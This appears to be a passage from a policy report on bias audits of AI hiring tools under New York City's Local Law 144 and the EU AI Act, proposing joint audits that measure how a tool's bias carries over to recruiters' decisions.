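New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

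The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool.

Many kinds of decision support fall outside the law. Under the city's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the main part in the decision.

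But advice can change decisions without being the main factor. In the earlier example, giving a skewed tool a 30% weight more than doubled the recruiter's gap. An employer that describes its tool as a minor input is making a claim about how much its recruiters rely on it, and would need something like a joint audit to check that claim.

For tools that score applicants, the required audit covers only the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the score an employer requires. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, but the top tenth consists of 130 men and 70 women. The official ratio of women's to men's rates is 1.00, but it would be 0.54 for an employer that interviews only the top tenth. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

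The rule is less clear about tools that select applicants. It defines the selection rate as the share of a group whom the employer moves forward or the tool classifies. In its example, 40 of 100 Hispanic women are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT" (the rule's abbreviation for such a tool). A recruiter may have selected them, so an auditor could reasonably count the final decisions. Gerchick and colleagues instead read the rule as referring to people whom the tool advances automatically. On either reading, the auditor doesn't have to find out how recruiters would decide without the tool, or how often they override it. The law therefore allows, at most, an audit of joint outcomes, and doesn't require anyone to measure bias transfer.

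Employers that have contributed their own data, or have never used the tool before, can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Pooling increases the sample size but can hide what one employer's recruiters do. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. The first chooses 420 men and 305 women, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.73. The second chooses 390 men and 360 women. The pooled ratio is 665 / 810 = 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the first employer's ratio does not.

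The city's own examples show how much audits can differ in precision. One covers 2,571 applicants of known sex, roughly enough to detect a 5-point gap. Another covers 168, and some of its subgroups contain only four people. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

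### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the other 98% did not necessarily break it. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, never by sex alone.

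Some of the published numbers had little connection with real hiring. The rule lets an auditor use "test data" when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random with a standard programming function. Such an audit would find no skew in any tool, however biased.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. The law requires auditors to report the number of these applicants, but doesn't require them to adjust the ratios to account for them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the ratios by assuming that they all belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them.

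In the larger of the city's examples, the tool selects 555 of 1,181 women, which gives a ratio of 0.98, but the calculation leaves out 250 people. If all 250 were unselected women, the women's rate would be 555 / 1,431 and the ratio would drop to 0.81. If all 250 were selected women, the ratio would rise to 1.17. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. That share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues made the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

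### The comptroller's review

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

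The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but most would still be audits of tools. Interviews could usefully reveal that recruiters rarely look beyond a tool's list, but not whether the list had changed whom they choose, which recruiters may not know themselves.

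### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs.

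These provisions name two ways bias could spread, but they don't require anyone to measure the joint decision. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with clear instructions, a warning and an override button, without finding out whether recruiters still follow skewed advice. Awareness may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had read a warning about one AI rated it just as fair as the other. Article 15 is about what the system learns from biased outputs, so it doesn't obviously apply if recruiters pick up a tool's bias and keep deciding that way after the employer has replaced the tool.

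These requirements do not yet bind recruitment tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, left Articles 14 and 15 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the rules will apply to employment tools from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

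Many tools that employers already use may stay outside the rules for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system introduced before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs a screening tool in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet these requirements.

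The same regulation does make joint audits easier. According to its preamble, harmful bias can result from what deployers (the organisations using a system) do, as well as from the system itself. A new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. But the article explicitly creates no obligation to look for such bias.

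Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. An employer could match logged recommendations with recruiters' decisions to calculate override rates by group. The logs won't include decisions made without the tool, and six months may be too short to study carry-over.

### Objections to joint audits

A joint audit costs more than an output audit, and few employers make 10,500 comparable decisions in a few months. But recruiters would make most of those decisions anyway, so the main expense is making half of them without the tool. Several employers could share an audit as long as each also published its own results with a margin of error. A small employer could test only for large effects, since 2,600 decisions are enough to detect a 10-point change. An employer with a few dozen vacancies a year would make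 too few decisions even for that, so the tool's supplier would have to organise the study among its customers.

The trial could also be unfair to applicants, because their chances depend on which recruiter they get. If the tool is skewed, some applicants are exposed to it, and if it is fairer than the recruiters, others go without it. The employer can limit the first risk by auditing the tool's output beforehand and rejecting the tool if its output has a large unexplained skew. It can also agree in advance to stop the trial if the gap passes a set limit. Introducing the tool everywhere without a trial would expose every applicant to an unmeasured effect.

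Privacy is a more awkward problem, because auditors need to know applicants' sex and ethnicity, which many applicants don't give and many employers prefer not to hold. Employers can still hide this information from recruiters without preventing an audit. The Danish portal masks gender in its search results, but Kaya and Bogers still analysed decisions by gender, using a mix of candidates' reports and their own inferences. Under Article 4a, an employer must establish that anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't be enough before using sensitive data. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amount of information missing from the New York audits suggests that even a well-designed joint audit should report a range, as Gerchick and colleagues did.

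The recruiters have a claim to privacy too. They may reasonably fear that their employer will use the results to judge them individually, and the results are too imprecise for that. For a recruiter who decides on 50 men and 50 women, the measured gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so someone with no bias could easily appear to favour men or women by 10 points. Employers should use the results to judge the tool and the procedure, and leave individual scores out of performance reviews.

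Recruiters who know about an audit may take more care to be fair while it lasts. Random assignment partly solves this problem. If being watched reduces the gap between candidate groups by 2 points both with and without the tool, the tool's estimated effect on the gap stays the same. But observation could also make recruiters scrutinise the tool's advice more closely, and then the audit would underestimate bias transfer in ordinary work. A finding of transfer is therefore more convincing than a finding of none. A long audit built on routine records should be less affected than a one-day exercise, and the employer can compare the first weeks with records from before it announced the audit. The employer should tell recruiters about the audit, but can describe it as a study of how well the tool works without saying which comparison it will make.

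Responsibility for the result is harder to settle, because the vendor controls the tool and the employer controls how people use it. A vendor might reasonably refuse responsibility for recruiters it has never met, and the employer might reply that it can't inspect the model. The law is also unsettled. Mills describes a case against the software company Workday that tests whether vendors can face discrimination claims, and Fisher Phillips describes proposals in New York State that would let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers.

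A joint audit can at least separate the tool's contribution from that of the employer's staff. Tool A's own ratio was 0.85. It would have risen to 0.89 if the recruiters had treated men and women alike, so the fall to 0.73 came from the recruiters. With tool B, the vendor supplied a skewed list and the employer's staff made up for it. The vendor could be responsible for publishing the tool's gap and building in the silent mode that the comparison needs. The employer could be responsible for running the trial and publishing the gap in its decisions.

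In the EU, the employer and the vendor might have difficulty sharing data, since Article 4a forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties. The employer could calculate the rates itself and send the vendor only the totals.
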